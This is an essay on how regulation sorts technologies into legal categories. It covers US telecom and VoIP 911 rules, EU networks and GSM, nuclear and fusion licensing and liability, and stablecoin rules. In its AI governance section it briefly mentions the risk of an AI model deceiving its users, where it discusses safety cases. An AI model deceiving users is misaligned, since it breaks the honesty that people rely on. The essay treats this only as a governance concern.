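The Communications Act of 1934 put telephone companies under one set of rules and radio stations under another, and Congress added a third set for cable television in 1984. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces all three. Each set suited its own network. A telephone company usually had a monopoly, so the law made it a common carrier, which has to serve everyone at reasonable prices and without undue discrimination. A radio station needed a license because frequencies were scarce. A cable company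 dug up streets, so it needed a city's permission. By 2002, when the National Research Council's *Broadband* reviewed this history, telephone and cable lines could both carry voice, video and data, and the old divisions no longer matched what customers were buying.

### The computer at the end of the line

The FCC first faced this problem in 1966, when businesses were starting to use distant computers over telephone lines. It held three long proceedings, the Computer Inquiries. Cannon (2003) explains in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that the first inquiry tried to separate the computers that ran the network from the computers that customers used through it. That separation didn't last, because a computer that forwards a message can also store and edit it.

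In its second inquiry, decided in 1980, the FCC classified services instead of machines. A basic service moved a customer's information from one place to another unchanged. An enhanced service did more, such as storing the information or letting the customer search a database. The FCC kept the common carrier rules for basic services and exempted enhanced ones.

The FCC worried that a telephone company could use its control of the only line into a building to favor its own data services, so it made the big carriers sell transmission to rival data companies on the same terms they gave themselves. At first it also made the largest carriers put their data services in separate companies. The third inquiry kept the two categories but replaced the separate-company requirement with other safeguards.

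In 1983 the FCC also exempted enhanced services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies. This exemption later let households stay on dial-up internet for hours at the price of a local call. Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success, which gives some support to people who want light rules for a young industry. But a small internet provider could operate without telephone regulation because the company that owned its customers' lines was still regulated and had a strict duty.

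### Regulatory parity for mobile phones

In the early 1990s cellular companies were common carriers, and some states regulated their prices. Companies that ran dispatch radio for taxis and delivery vans were private carriers with far fewer rules. Then a dispatch company called Fleet Call, which later became Nextel, won permission to turn its channels into a digital network and sell mobile calls to the public. Cellular companies objected that a direct competitor would not have to follow the same rules they did.

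Congress agreed in 1993, when a section of that year's budget law sorted every mobile service into a commercial or a private class, as Johnston describes in *Regulatory Treatment of Mobile Services*. A service was commercial if a company sold it to the public for profit and it connected to the telephone network, or if it was the functional equivalent of such a service. People in the industry called the goal regulatory parity, meaning that mobile services competing for the same customers should face the same rules.

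Congress made every commercial mobile company a common carrier, but it stopped states from setting mobile prices and let the FCC drop parts of telephone law that competition had made unnecessary. The FCC (1994) then dropped several requirements, including the one to file price lists. Even so, RCR Wireless reported that wireless firms resented having to follow so many rules written for landline monopolies.

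Parity also ended a rule that had long barred telephone companies from holding dispatch radio licenses. According to FCC records, the 1993 law's drafters had singled out that ban for review, and the FCC lifted it in 1995. Mobile prices fell a great deal over the decade, though probably more because the FCC auctioned new licenses to competitors than because of parity.

### Two categories, each with a bundle of duties

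The Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended the FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced services to the whole industry under new names. A telecommunications service offers, to the public and for a fee, to transmit information the user chooses without changing its form or content. An information service offers a way to store, process or retrieve information over telecommunications. The definition of a telecommunications service applies "regardless of the facilities used" (quoted in the FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection*, 2025), so it doesn't depend on the technology.

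Classifying a service as telecommunications or information caused trouble because it settled several duties at once. A telecommunications service had to offer reasonable prices, connect with other networks, protect customers' records and help pay for rural service. An information service had none of these duties automatically. Each duty has its own purpose, and a service might need one but not another.

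### Calling 911 on an internet phone

Internet telephone service, or VoIP (voice over internet protocol), turns speech into data and sends it over a broadband connection. Vonage, the leading American provider in the early 2000s, sold an adapter that worked anywhere with broadband, and let customers choose an area code from anywhere in the country. Both features caused problems for 911, the American emergency number. The routers that direct 911 calls to the nearest emergency center did not recognize out-of-area numbers, and because customers could move the adapter, Vonage had no reliable way to know where a caller was.

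In 2003 Minnesota's utility commission ordered Vonage to get a telephone company's certificate, which required an approved 911 plan. A federal judge blocked the order, ruling that Vonage sold an information service, and in November 2004 the FCC overrode Minnesota because internet calls cross state lines. Neither decision replaced the state's 911 requirement with a federal one.

In February 2005, a 17-year-old in Houston could not reach the police by dialing 911 on her family's Vonage phone when intruders shot her parents, according to *Texas sues Vonage over 911 problems* (JURIST, 2005). *Vonage Defends Manually Activated 911 Calling* (Naraine, 2005) reports that customers had to switch on 911 calling themselves, and that those who had not done so heard a recording telling them to use another telephone. Even when customers had switched it on, most calls went to the emergency center's administrative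 office.

In a second case, Cheryl Waller of Deltona, Florida, testified in person to the FCC that when her three-month-old daughter stopped breathing in March, she dialed 911 several times and each time heard a recording telling her to hang up and dial 911. According to Abramson (2005), in *Internet Phone Firms Ordered to Ensure 911 Service*, she ran to a neighbor's phone, but medics could not revive the baby.

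The FCC acted on the day of the hearing, May 19, 2005. Its *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) applied to any internet phone service that could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. Within 120 days, providers had to send every 911 call to the local emergency center over the dedicated emergency network, along with a callback number and the customer's registered address. They had to make 911 a standard feature that customers could not decline, warn customers of any limits on 911 service, and supply warning stickers to put near the phone.

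In the order, the FCC did not decide whether internet phone service was a telecommunications service or an information service, and said it had authority either way. It reasoned that customers whose service lets them do "everything (or nearly everything) the customer could do using an analog telephone" can reasonably expect 911 to work. This is parity by function, since the FCC imposed the 911 duty because of what the service does, without applying the rest of telephone regulation.

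Vonage had argued that it told customers about the limits of its 911 service. The FCC decided that disclosure was not enough. That was the better view, because a guest or babysitter who picks up the phone in an emergency won't have read the terms of service.

### The same duty on a different timetable

Several small providers sued over the deadline. Jason Talley, the chief executive of Nuvio, said in InternetNews' *VoIP Off The E911 Hook* that wireless companies had been allowed 10 years to meet their emergency-call duties. His industry feared that a 120-day deadline would be financially disastrous. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), writing that "surely different technologies may reasonably bear different regulatory burdens." The FCC had a good reason for a shorter deadline because internet phone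 companies could reuse equipment already developed for wireless 911.

The court also relied on evidence that a contractor already sold a suitable system and that Vonage had agreed to use it in Verizon's territory. The FCC still softened the deadline in November by letting providers keep existing customers who lacked the full service, although it expected them to stop signing up new customers in areas without it. In mid-December Vonage announced that all its customers had access to enhanced 911, according to Network Computing's *More Vonage VoIP Users Get E911 Service* (2005).

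The companies had pointed out a gap in the order. Internet phone providers needed access to emergency networks that mostly belonged to local telephone companies, their competitors. Telecommunications carriers had a legal right to that access, but internet phone companies did not clearly have one, because nobody had decided whether they were carriers. Vonage complained that some telephone companies had refused to cooperate. The court accepted the FCC's prediction that those companies would start cooperating.

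Congress filled the gap with the *NET 911 Improvement Act of 2008*. One clause, headed "Parity," gave internet phone companies access to 911 networks on the same rates and terms as mobile companies. Other clauses gave them the same protection from lawsuits over emergency calls, which the FCC had declined to grant, and kept states from charging their customers higher 911 fees than telephone customers paid. The Act also put the 911 duty in statute, so it would survive if a court struck down the FCC's rule, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues New 911 Access Rules for VoIP Service* (2008) noted.

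Fears that the industry would collapse proved wrong. By June 2024, internet-based service made up 74.5% of American home landline connections and about 80% of business ones, according to the FCC. The duty was therefore compatible with rapid growth, though these figures don't measure how many lives the rule saved.

The functional test had weaknesses. A provider could avoid the 911 requirement by offering only outgoing calls, and the FCC didn't extend the requirement to those services until 2019. Emergency centers also received the customer's registered address, so if someone called while traveling and hadn't updated it, an ambulance could go to the wrong place.

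### Still unclassified after twenty years

The FCC has never decided which category internet phone service belongs in. Instead, it has added duties one at a time. *VoIP, Title II, And The "Briar Patch"* (Marashlian, 2026) lists number portability, disability access, privacy, outage reporting and measures against robocalls among them. On May 11, 2026, the Communications Workers of America, a union, asked the FCC to classify internet calls as a telecommunications service. The consumer advocates of NASUCA (2022) had supported the same step, arguing that customers are making a phone call whichever technology they use.

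Public Knowledge (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the FCC's power to make companies connect calls rests on the traditional telephone networks. Once the last of these networks close, it argues, an internet phone company could shut down overnight and leave customers without 911. The FCC has proposed eliminating by the end of 2028 the special duties of the old local monopolies to connect with competitors.

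Classifying internet phone companies as common carriers could make fraud harder to fight. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues consumer fraud, generally has no authority over common carriers. In January 2024, 45 state attorneys general warned that the label could weaken their cases against internet phone companies that help route illegal robocalls, since those cases rely on a Federal Trade Commission rule. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, made a similar objection in February. Consumer groups are on both sides of the issue because the same label controls both the right to a phone connection and the tools for fighting fraud.

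### Broadband changes category four times

In broadband, the legal category determined which rules applied. In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an information service, so cable companies had no duty to share their lines with rival internet providers, although telephone companies still had to share theirs. Brand X, a small California provider, wanted the same right to use cable lines. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's classification by six votes to three, because the statute was ambiguous and courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading. Weeks later the FCC gave cable and telephone companies the same rules by moving telephone companies' broadband into the lighter category and removing their duty to share.

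The argument then shifted to net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favor particular websites and services. The FCC banned blocking and unreasonable discrimination in 2010. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's finding that providers had both the motive and the ability to harm online services. But it struck down the bans because the FCC could not impose what amounted to common carrier duties on companies it had classified as information services.

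So the FCC changed the classification, and changed it again with each new administration.

| FCC decision | Category for broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

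Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that the courts could uphold opposite readings because each reading only had to be reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference, so the Sixth Circuit had to pick the best reading and held that broadband providers offer only an information service. The FCC now has little direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). State net neutrality laws remain in force. The privacy group EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) adds that the FCC's 2024 order would probably also have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent.

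The two parties disagreed less about the rule than the litigation suggests. In January 2015, Republican committee leaders circulated a draft bill that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes while keeping broadband an information service. Democrats objected that it would also stop the FCC from dealing with new abuses, so the dispute over classification was a substantive one about who would write future rules. Because of that dispute, Congress never enacted a ban that both sides were willing to write. By contrast, it had put the 911 duty into statute three years after the FCC's order without classifying anything. A dispute over whether an AI system is legally a product or a service could likewise block rules that both sides support if testing, reporting and liability all depended on the answer.

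### Europe tries one category for every network

The European Union's 2002 framework put telephone, cable, mobile and satellite networks into a single category, electronic communications, and told national regulators to give great weight to keeping rules neutral among them. Regulators defined a market, checked whether any company dominated it, and imposed duties on any that did, whatever kind of network it owned. Most of the duties fell on former telephone monopolies, because they still owned most of the lines.

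The single category still covered only services that mainly convey signals, and companies argued about whether that included software that runs over someone else's network. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the category included Skype's service for calling ordinary telephone numbers but not Gmail.

By then the EU had adopted its 2018 Electronic Communications Code, which extended telecom rules to messaging apps and divided them by whether they use telephone numbers from the public numbering plan. An app that lets people call ordinary numbers has to connect emergency calls, much like an interconnected service in the United States. An app such as WhatsApp, which only connects its own users, doesn't have to connect emergency calls, but it does have to keep its service secure. Regulators can also order such apps to work with one another in narrow circumstances. The Code thus matches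 each app's duties to what the app can do.

The wider category also brought messaging apps under an older EU privacy law for electronic communications in December 2020, before lawmakers had dealt with the side effects. Some companies had been scanning messages for images of child abuse, and Facebook stopped doing so in the EU because of the change. The EU passed a temporary exception for this scanning in 2021.

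On January 21, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace the Code with one regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital networks act legislation* (2026), the aim is for telecoms rules to apply uniformly across the EU. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the proposal includes interoperability mandates for messaging services that don't use telephone numbers.

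Telecom companies also wanted large online platforms to pay network fees, since a few of them account for much of the traffic, but the Commission dropped the idea, as Agence Europe's *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of "network fees"* reports. The case for these fees resembles the cost-causation argument in electricity, but it is weaker. A data center asks the utility for a power line, while a video travels over a network because a subscriber who already pays for internet access requested it.

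The proposal needs approval from both the Council of the European Union and the Parliament, and in June 2026 it was still at an early stage. The Council's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) was a progress report to ministers, and two parliamentary committees had just published draft opinions, according to MediaLaws' *Digital Networks Act Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### GSM, a standard backed by law

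Europe's best-known success in telecommunications came from a rule that favored one technology. In the 1980s European countries had several incompatible mobile phone systems, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) reserved part of the 900 MHz radio band for a single digital system, which became GSM. The first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991, and by the mid-2000s GSM served about four-fifths of the world's mobile customers.

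The United States let each company choose its own technology, which led to several incompatible digital systems. In 2000 about 40% of Americans had a mobile subscription, compared with roughly 60% of western Europeans. Pricing also contributed to that gap, since Americans usually paid to receive mobile calls, while Europeans mostly did not, and cheap local calls gave Americans less reason to give up their landlines.

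Europe's later use of the same tool is a better test. In 1990 a directive modeled closely on the GSM one reserved frequencies for a common paging system, ERMES. Few customers wanted it despite the reserved frequencies, partly because GSM phones could soon receive text messages, and the EU repealed the directive in 2005.

GSM also had unusual advantages before the law. European telephone administrations had been designing it together since 1982, and the directive records that they and the equipment manufacturers supported it. The main problem was coordination, because a phone is more useful when it works on every network, and a radio system needs the same frequencies in neighboring countries. A specific rule suits coordination well, but GSM is much weaker evidence for a specific rule against pollution or unsafe products, where companies don't need to use the same technology to solve the problem.

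Choosing one system had a drawback later. American companies were free to try CDMA, a different way of sharing radio frequencies that fits more calls into the same space. It worked well enough that Europe based its own third-generation standard, UMTS, on a version of it. Yet the 900 MHz band, whose frequencies carry farther and let companies cover the countryside with fewer masts, stayed closed to UMTS until 2009, 22 years after the directive. The European Parliament approved the change with 578 votes in favor, according to EUbusiness. The sunset clause that Koops recommended for technology-specific laws would have forced that vote years earlier.

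## Nuclear power: a law of its own

Congress gave atomic energy its own law in 1946, eleven years before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the wartime bomb project from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the government the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A second act, in 1954, let licensed private companies own reactors, although the government still owned the fuel until 1964.

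The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and by the early 1970s many critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. Congress broke up the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety work in January 1975, with no duty to promote the industry.

### What a license requires

Nobody may build a power reactor in the United States until the NRC has judged the design and the site safe. Under the original procedure, a company applies for a construction permit and later for an operating license, but since 1989 it has also been able to apply for both at once. The company has to describe the accidents its plant must withstand, such as a broken cooling pipe, and show by calculation and testing that people nearby would not receive too much radiation. NRC engineers question the analysis, an independent panel called the Advisory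 Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives a second opinion, and the agency holds a hearing. The applicant pays for the engineers' time, normally at $337 an hour in 2026, according to *NRC news*, a bulletin from the American Nuclear Society.

People have justified this treatment by pointing to nuclear power's link to weapons, its origin as government property, and the severity of its rare accidents. Each reason supports different rules. The plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and used fuel contains plutonium. That justifies guarding and counting the fuel, but it has little to do with whether a reactor's cooling pumps are reliable. Government ownership explains why the law began as it did, since in 1946 there was no private industry for ordinary law to govern, but it's a poor reason for special rules now that private companies own most American reactors.

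Severe accidents are the main reason for advance approval. Coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so a law that ranked industries by deaths would be stricter with coal. But coal does its damage steadily, so a regulator can measure it and tighten the limits. A reactor can run for years without hurting anyone and then force a whole city to evacuate, as Chernobyl did in 1986. This difference affects when the regulator should step in, but it doesn't show that the rules for reactors should be stricter overall.

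### Who pays after an accident

Utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to enter the business in the 1950s if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay and ensures some money is available. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for reactors of 100 MW or more.

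| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Secondary | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, about $0.8 billion in total |

The industry's liability for one accident therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Owners pay the secondary layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. In return for the cap, owners take on all liability for harm to the public, including harm caused by their suppliers' mistakes, and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release.

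No American accident has come close to the cap. The worst was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, after which insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurers' total payments for claims and litigation at about $71 million. At Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

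Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry from paying for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that the act assures victims of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both are right. Without the act, victims of a very large accident could sue for all their losses and collect only what a bankrupt utility had left.

The law also treats similar plants differently because its threshold applies to each reactor's size. A plant with six of the American company NuScale's 77 MW reactors produces 462 MW but stays out of the secondary layer because each reactor is under 100 MW. One policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the government would pay further damages up to a limit of $560 million. A single 462 MW reactor would need the full $500 million policy and would have to join the secondary layer.

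### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a reactor accident would do $100 billion of harm (H) and the company running the reactor has $10 billion of assets (A). A court cannot collect more than the company owns, so if the chance of an accident is p, the company's expected loss is p × min(H, A), where min means the smaller of the two. Society's expected loss is p × H.

Now suppose that better safety equipment costs $150 million and cuts the chance of an accident over the plant's life from 0.5% to 0.25%.

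- Society gains 0.25% × $100 billion = $250 million, so the equipment is worth buying.
- The company gains 0.25% × $10 billion = $25 million, so it loses $125 million by buying it.

A company that cared only about its own money would skip the equipment, even if it were certain that victims would sue. The equipment would pay for itself only if the company had at least $60 billion in assets. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the equipment before the plant opens, because the rule doesn't depend on what the company could pay after an accident. The same reasoning applies to any industry where one accident could cost more than the company is worth, which may include AI.

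Price-Anderson weakens the incentive further. After a $100 billion accident, the company responsible would owe the secondary layer at most $165.9 million for its reactor, the same as the owner of every other reactor in the country. Cutting the chance of the accident by 0.25 percentage points would reduce its expected payment by only about $400,000. The act improves compensation but reduces deterrence, which makes advance approval more necessary.

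The example leaves out the company's own losses in smaller accidents. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a reactor after about three months of commercial service, and the cleanup cost around $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid the public. Owners therefore have strong reasons to prevent a meltdown even if nobody sues. The example also assumes that a court can identify the victims. If a release of radiation caused a few hundred extra cancers over 30 years, doctors could not tell them from the thousands that would have happened anyway, so liability would deter even less than the formula implies.

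The formula's most important limit is that it doesn't determine how much safety a regulator should require. If the chance of an accident were a hundred times smaller, spending the same $150 million on the equipment would bring society only $2.5 million in expected benefit. A regulator that still required the equipment would waste the money, and no lawsuit would reveal the mistake. The formula shows why the decision shouldn't be left to the company, but the regulator needs a good estimate of p to make it well.

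### Rules written for one kind of reactor

Almost all American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from solid fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission issued its main licensing rules, known as Part 50, in 1956, and NRC (2026) acknowledges that they were built around this technology. The rules fit other designs badly. For example, light-water rules aim to keep the fuel from overheating and melting, but in some molten-salt reactors the fuel is already liquid. The developer of such a reactor had to request and explain an exemption from each rule that made no sense for the design.

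Even light-water designs took a long time to approve. NuScale applied for approval of an early version of its small reactor at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished certifying it in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million preparing the application. Between 1978 and 2012 the NRC authorized no construction of new power reactors, though slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates contributed to that as much as regulation did.

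A faster license alone would not have made the Vogtle project in Georgia cheap. The NRC took about four years to license the two new reactors, and building them took another eleven or twelve. The bill passed $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate, after design changes, poor work and the bankruptcy of the main contractor. The NRC's quality rules during construction also added to the cost, so nobody can neatly separate the causes.

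Congress and the White House have been pushing the NRC to change. A 2019 law gave it until the end of 2027 to write rules for any type of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay and required the agency to update its mission so that it does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month deadline for deciding on new reactors and ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules.

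The NRC issued the new rules, Part 53, in March 2026, and they took effect on April 29. They set safety goals and let the developer show how its design meets them. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expected reviews to take 18 months or less and applications to cost perhaps half as much. The law firm summary *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, from Beveridge & Diamond, says this freedom also means more work for the applicant, who has to build detailed models of the plant's risks.

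Part 53 is optional, and it wasn't neutral enough to cover every reactor. That same spring, the NRC proposed another set of rules for very small "microreactors" and other reactors with similar risks. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the agency considered using Part 53 for them and decided against it. The new category at least depends partly on risk, so a reactor can qualify even if it isn't very small.

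Other changes affect how much the NRC checks. In July 2026 it proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable," while keeping the dose limits (Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026)). The principle had required plants to keep reducing doses that were already within the limits. A rule announced in October lets developers use test results from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have authorized, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). In November the NRC limited the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

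Although some of these changes remove rules that had lost their purpose, others remove a second review. The danger is that the NRC will start promoting the industry it regulates, the same conflict that led Congress to split the old Commission. Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025, and the executive order gave the White House a larger role in reviewing the agency's rules. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) discusses six more reform bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September, and argues that the reforms will last only if they also preserve safety oversight and public confidence.

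### Fusion as a control case

Comparing fusion with existing reactors is close to a controlled experiment, because both are called "nuclear" and have the same regulator, but their hazards differ. Existing reactors split heavy atoms, a process called fission. The chain reaction can be stopped in seconds, but the used fuel keeps producing heat for a long time. That heat melted the cores at Fukushima after a tsunami knocked out the cooling.

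A fusion machine joins light atoms in an extremely hot gas called a plasma. If anything disturbs the plasma, the reaction stops by itself, and the NRC expects the leftover heat to be too low to require emergency cooling. The machines contain no fissile material, so a runaway chain reaction is impossible. They do hold tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and their neutrons make the surrounding structure radioactive. The NRC expects a credible accident to expose someone outside the site to less than 1 rem of radiation, which is less than the average American normally receives in two years (*Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, 2026).

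The NRC's staff had given the commissioners three options for fusion machines. They could apply the reactor rules, the lighter rules for byproduct material, or a hybrid of the two. The byproduct rules cover radioactive substances in equipment ranging from portable gauges to industrial irradiators. The staff recommended the hybrid, according to CATF, an environmental group. Fusion machines would start under the byproduct rules, and the NRC would later write criteria for moving riskier designs to the reactor rules. In April 2023 the commissioners chose the byproduct rules (NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2023)), and the ADVANCE Act made that choice law by classing fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator.

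A fusion company still needs a license before it operates. It must limit radiation doses, account for its tritium and plan for waste. If someone off-site could receive more than 1 rem, it also needs an emergency plan for the surrounding area. But it avoids the reactor review, and a state can issue the license. Tennessee became the first state with its own fusion rules in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). On August 31 the state announced a license for Type One Energy, which plans a prototype and then a 400 MW plant near Oak Ridge (Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026)).

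The decision was a good use of the parity argument. The 2019 law had listed fusion among the "advanced nuclear reactors," and a regulator that relied on that label would have applied rules about chain reactions to machines that cannot have one. The weak point is that the NRC is judging the hazard from designs and experiments, because no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. The commissioners told the staff to come back to them if a future design was much more dangerous. The hybrid would have prepared criteria for that case, but it would have left developers unsure which rules would apply to them.

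### What nuclear regulation can teach about AI

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz found that critics usually object that the two technologies differ, but that many authors don't need them to be closely alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others use failures as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a treaty that locks in one country's lead.

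Copying an actual regulation requires more similarity between the industries, and the works on domestic safety come closest to showing it. Several recommend versions of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular plant is acceptably safe. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. This approach transfers well because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance what the technology will look like, but it does require an agreed way to measure danger. Nuclear engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, while AI developers have much less evidence for estimating how often a model will deceive its users.

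Incident reporting transfers to AI more easily, and Three Mile Island shows why it matters. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water, but caught the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both plants warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the fuel. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made that mistake 18 months later. AI developers could report near misses to one another. Hatz cites a proposal that developers decide beforehand which events count, since a company is a poor judge of that in the middle of a scandal.

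After the accident the utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each member. Unplanned shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year around 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, though the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, so the institute was not the only cause. The utilities had an unusual reason to be honest with one another, because each would have to help pay for anyone else's accident and all of them would suffer from the public reaction. AI companies share the second risk but have no common insurance pool. The institute also keeps its grades confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them.

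The proposal that gets the most attention is an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one version. Governments would first require companies to report very large training runs, then to submit safety cases, and eventually to get permission before starting them. An international agency would check the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.

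Belfield's best evidence is the supply chain. Each type of equipment on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, so a regulator could find the companies that matter. But Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let developers do without huge concentrations of chips.

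Hatz collects the main objections. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. If some goes missing, the inventory comes up short. Someone who steals an AI model copies a file and leaves the original in place. Chips can be counted, but they aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Controlling them also does nothing about a model that has already been released. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, nevertheless argues that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and start developing the methods early.

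Nuclear technology also changes slowly and stays in a few places. The United States has 94 operating reactors, most of them decades old, and an inspector can spend a career learning a handful of designs. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an 18-month review, the NRC's new target, could easily outlast the model under review. Inspectors could watch the few companies that train the largest models, but nobody could station inspectors everywhere people use those models.

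The IAEA also has trouble enforcing its findings, even though nuclear material can be weighed. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. A national regulator, however, can shut down a plant on its own territory, so a government could adopt safety cases and incident reports for AI without waiting for a treaty.

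## Finance: same activity, same risk, same rules

Financial law, like American telephone law, has traditionally sorted companies into types. Banks follow banking law, insurers follow insurance law, and both need a license before they open. In the 2010s technology companies began moving money and making loans without a banking license, and banks complained that they faced tougher rules than competitors selling the same service. Their slogan was "same activity, same regulation." Restoy (2021), in *Regulating fintech*, explains that the industry proposed it first, to remove a competitor's advantage, and that regulators took it up to stop companies from escaping a rule by doing regulated work through an unregulated firm.

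The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2023), through which the major economies coordinate financial rules, based its framework for crypto-assets on a longer version, "same activity, same risk, same regulation." Under that version, a company can ask for lighter rules by showing that it does the same thing more safely, and a regulator can justify stricter rules by showing that the company does it less safely. A note by the FSB (2025) and IOSCO, the association of securities regulators, loosened the wording again to "same regulation/regulatory outcome," which lets a country reach the same level of safety by different means.

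### Which bank rules apply to stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Buyers can spend or trade the tokens while the issuer invests their money. A bank also owes depositors their money on demand and uses it in the meantime. Both can therefore suffer a run, in which customers all ask for their money at once because they fear the last in line will get nothing. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion behind USDC, the second-largest stablecoin. USDC fell below 88 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits.

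Congress regulated stablecoins in the *GENIUS Act* (2025). The European Union had already done so in its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, whose stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024. Both laws copied some banking rules and left out others.

| Rule for banks | US dollar stablecoins | EU stablecoins tied to one currency |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before opening | Yes, from a federal or state regulator | Yes, only banks and licensed e-money firms may issue |
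| Checks against money laundering | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on investing customers' money | Stricter than for banks, mainly cash, deposits and Treasury debt of 93 days or less | Stricter than for banks, with at least 30% in bank deposits for e-money firms |
| Minimum capital | Tailored to each issuer | For e-money firms, about 2% of tokens outstanding, or 3% for the largest coins |
| Deposit insurance | No | No |
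| Freedom to pay interest | No | No, and exchanges may not pay it either |

Stablecoin issuers face almost the same money-laundering rules as banks because criminals can move money through a token as easily as through a bank account. They don't face the same capital rules, which address a risk that issuers mostly don't take. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before customers do. Banks need a lot of it because they lend out deposits for years to borrowers who might default. U.S. stablecoin issuers may not make such loans, so Congress told regulators to require no more capital than an issuer needs to keep operating.

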